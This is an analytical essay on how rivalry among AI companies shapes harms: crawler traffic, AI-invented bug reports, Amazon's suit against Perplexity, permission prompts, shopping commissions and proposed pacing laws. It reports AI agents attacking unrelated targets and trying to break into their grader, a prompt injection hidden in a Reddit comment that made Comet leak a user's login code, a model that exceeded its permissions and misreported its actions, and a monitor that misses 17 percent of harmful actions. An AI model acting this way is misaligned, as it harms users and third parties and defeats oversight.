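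Business buyers can catch this by checking how many customers write again the next day. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees and cut the time per query from 11 minutes to under two. A year later, its chief executive said that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring customer service staff again. Klarna would have wanted to save money even without competitors, but competition gave it a reason to change course because unhappy customers could leave.

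Legal rulings can also make companies pay for poor quality. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund policy. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### Traffic, bug reports and an attack

Wikipedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, so those pages are cheaper to serve than obscure ones, which have to come from a central data center. People mostly read popular pages, but bots collecting text read everything. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to need the central data center. Wikimedia's bandwidth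 use for images and video had also grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mainly because of bots.

These figures cover all bots, including those of search engines, and much of the AI traffic collects training data instead of carrying out a user's task. But they show one way rivalry itself adds to the cost. Five rival AI companies each make their own copy of Wikipedia when a single company could copy it once, much as two ride-hailing companies each need their own reserve of idle cars. Wikimedia sells a shared feed that avoids this duplication, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. These sales are evidence against the prediction that the website will keep bearing the cost.

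Small sites have less bargaining power. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported that one AI crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of its files in May 2024, which cost Read the Docs over $5,000 in bandwidth charges. A bug made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. The crawler's owner had little reason to look for the bug because Read the Docs was paying for the bandwidth.

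The scarce resource for software maintainers is time. Curl is a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, and more than 15 percent of the reports used to be genuine. In 2025 that share fell below 5 percent as people submitted flaws that AI had invented. A drop from 15 to 5 percent means maintainers have to read 20 reports to find a real flaw instead of about seven. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

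By April, Stenberg said that good reports had replaced most of the nonsense, but so many arrived that he spent hours a day on them. Everyone who uses curl benefits from those reports, while a few maintainers still do the extra work. Bounty hunters were competing for curl's money, but competition between AI companies had little to do with the number of reports, because a single company selling one good model would have led to just as many.

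The most alarming harm to outsiders so far came from a swarm of OpenAI's agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs a competitor, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Attacking a grader is an extreme case of chasing a measured score, and it could also happen at a company without rivals if that company trained its agents to score well.

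### Amazon against Perplexity

The assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop for its user. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity to stop using the assistant on Amazon.com, then sued in November 2025. Mondaq reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human visitor to get around technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was suppressing a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

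Both complaints may be fair. Amazon took in more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable lamp ignores the ads. But lost ad revenue differs from Wikimedia's bandwidth costs, because if sellers spend less on ads and shoppers pay less for lamps, they keep much of the money Amazon loses. Amazon also offers its own shopping assistant, so it competes with outside agents as well as being affected by them.

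In March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and barred its AI agents from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order, then overturned it on August 4. It reasoned that when users send an agent to Amazon, the users are accessing Amazon's computers. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). In September the court let the ruling stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

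The Ninth Circuit held only that Amazon was unlikely to win its case against Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, as *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026) explains. *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their decision. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. A court might rule differently on an agent that worked more independently of its user.

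We would expect this persistence from a small company like Perplexity, which would lose shoppers to other agents if it stayed off Amazon, the largest store. A sole maker of shopping agents would also want access to Amazon, but it could negotiate with less risk of losing shoppers.

Amazon has been on the other side of the same argument. Around the start of 2026, small retailers complained that it had listed their products without asking them so that its agent, Buy for Me, could order from their websites. Some received orders for products they didn't have in stock. Amazon replied that the program brought them new customers and that they could opt out by email. Because they were included by default, the retailers had to discover the listings and opt out themselves.

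### Fewer interruptions

A coding agent that asks permission before every command is tiresome to supervise. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users of their coding tools turn off these requests. OpenAI and Google call the option "yolo", while Anthropic's version has "dangerously" in its name. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have heard the same complaint from programmers.

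Anthropic has also removed permission prompts in more careful ways. In 2025 it confined its coding agent, Claude Code, to a walled-off part of the computer, which cut prompts by 84 percent in internal use. In March 2026 it reported that users approved 93 percent of the remaining kind of prompt and introduced a mode in which a second AI model decides what to block. In a small sample of real cases where the agent had overstepped, that model missed 17 percent.

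The second model misses 17 percent of harmful actions, so if an agent attempts ten, it stops about eight. A user who has stopped reading the prompts and rejects 7 percent of them more or less at random would stop fewer than one. A careful user would do much better than that, so the comparison depends on how people behave. Companies removed prompts, as predicted, but the number of prompts is a poor measure of safety.

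Browser agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, and asking the user for permission only partly prevents it. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could take over Perplexity's Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, it could look up the user's email address and a one-time login code and post them for the attacker. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw and that nobody had been harmed, but Brave tested again and found the fix incomplete.

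Anthropic first offered its browser agent to only 1,000 subscribers. Its defenses lowered the success rate of test attacks from 23.6 to 11.2 percent, and in November 2025 attacks on a newer model succeeded about 1 percent of the time in a different test. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser to a much wider public in October 2025, then wrote in December that such attacks were unlikely ever to be fully solved.

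Atlas launched with a known, unsolved weakness, which is consistent with a race, but a company without rivals might also have decided it was useful enough to release. Competition clearly helped by giving Brave a reason to look for Comet's flaw and disclose it publicly. Stolen login codes are easier to publicize than extra traffic on somebody else's server, so competition probably protects users better than it protects websites.

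### Commissions and pricing agents

In September 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users buy from some shops without leaving the conversation, and charged those shops a fee on each sale. It said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT took into account whether each shop offered this checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI justified this as convenient for users, and it may well have been, but it could also give shops that paid OpenAI an advantage over others.

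Suppose one shop sells a lamp for $50 and pays a 4 percent commission, and another sells the same lamp for $49 and pays nothing. Sending the buyer to the first shop costs the buyer $1 and earns the agent's maker $2. A company with no competitors would have the same incentive and less risk of being found out, because no other agent could point the buyer to the $49 lamp. Competition should therefore reduce steering toward shops that pay commissions, at least for buyers who compare. But people use a shopping agent largely to avoid comparing, and few will use a second one to check the first.

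OpenAI scaled back its checkout in March 2026 and let shops use their own, so the arrangement did not last long enough to provide much evidence about steering. A proper test would list identical products from two shops, only one of which pays, and count how often the agent recommends each.

The prediction of higher prices is based on the simulated markets and on older pricing software. Shopping agents might instead lower prices by helping buyers notice cheaper shops sooner, unless these agents take the first offer or sellers' agents match every price cut immediately.

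### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its permissions and reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

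Neither problem shows up in a count of finished tasks. A customer who receives working code and a false account of how the agent produced it may be satisfied. If agent companies cared only about what buyers compare, OpenAI would have released the model, so its decision not to is evidence against the strongest version of the first and third predictions.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for restraint. A business that gives an agent access to its files and email can be badly harmed if the agent exceeds its permissions, and the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents had recently been in the news. Waiting did OpenAI little commercial harm, since GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. We can't tell whether it would have held the model back if a competitor's agent had been far ahead.

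Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that sets its own release standard can also lower it, and outsiders would learn of the change only if the company told them.

### Amodei's plan for binding rules

Many experts share the worry behind that argument. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between AI developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, tied for the most severe, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nothing more is done. With practical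 safeguards, they put the chance no higher than 10 percent. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold than a million deaths.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to enforce a slower pace. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and its rivals then copy it. For example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But Amodei also calls the commercial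 race to the bottom "very real", and now wants rules for every company at or near the frontier.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the five proposals. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine the model and could block its training or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company could go ahead with a model that passed set capability levels only if safety and security had kept up.

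Anthropic has started doing some of this alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If it leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. A company without rivals would lose far less by waiting, so this is one of the clearer cases in which competition increases what a company gives up by being cautious.

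Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models may be enough to reach a dangerous level. Over six generations, 14-day waits total 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait.

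David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios column. The charge is that large companies want rules that keep small ones out. Audits and resident evaluators do burden smaller companies more. If they cost $200 million a year, they would take 1 percent of $20 billion in annual revenue but 20 percent of $1 billion.

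Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. The rules would not apply to companies well behind the frontier, which could use the leaders' waiting periods to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei opposing weaker liability for harm by AI companies and supporting states' freedom to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted only protection would more likely ask for the opposite. Anthropic may still benefit from the rules, but delivery platforms also benefited from agreeing to pause delivery timers at red lights, and that change made their riders safer.

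Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts the strategy behind it, because a company that races to the frontier to set an example also makes its rivals race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland favors pausing AI research and negotiating an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

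*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills for Congress to consider. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. One would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Amodei's principles also focus on catastrophic risks, and would do little to reduce the load on Wikimedia's bandwidth or Stenberg's inbox. Those problems call for more routine remedies, such as fees for heavy crawling and a way for small sites to collect them.

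### When no company intends the harm

Rules for individual companies may not address a further danger. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) argues that automated companies could together destroy humanity without any single person or system being the cause. In one of the essay's stories, companies buy software that manages their staff. Companies that automate make deals faster, so their competitors fall behind. Eventually the automated companies mostly trade with one another, too fast for boards or regulators to follow. People get plenty of cheap goods, so they have trouble showing that anything is wrong. By the time they object, they depend on the companies, whose production slowly uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

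In Critch's second version of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in the third, the banks automate too instead of dropping out. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure rewards whoever takes the next step, whatever the order. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if one person wanders off or another takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one company would therefore not be enough, so Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate.

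Other researchers reply that the story assumes its conclusion. If each company's AI served its owners, it would automate and compete just as hard, but it would still give them the proceeds, warn the board about where things were heading, and work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. On this view, a company that lets its owners starve has an AI with the wrong goals, which is a familiar problem of building a single system properly.

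Critch answers that alignment, or how well an AI serves the people it works for, comes in degrees. Suppose an AI chief executive checks its plans with the board every week. The board finds that rivals without such meetings move faster, so it tells the AI to stop asking. The AI obeys, and makes more choices that the board would have rejected. Every board wishes the others would bring the meetings back, but none will go first. The same pressure removes permission prompts from coding agents, though those agents make much lower-level decisions.

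They also disagree about how much a company must give up to keep serving people. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while another pays its owners enough to slow its growth to 9 percent. After 50 years the second company is 63 percent as large as the first, but it has grown to 74 times its original size and paid its owners throughout. Being smaller threatens the company's survival only if the larger one can take what it has, through war or because property rights have broken down. Critch expects ignoring human values to give companies an early advantage of more than one percentage point. Neither side has data from a real economy of automated companies.

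Even if the reply is right, owners are better protected than everyone else. An AI that serves its shareholders perfectly has no more reason to avoid harming a stranger's water supply than Uber and Lyft had to avoid harming the drivers they locked out.
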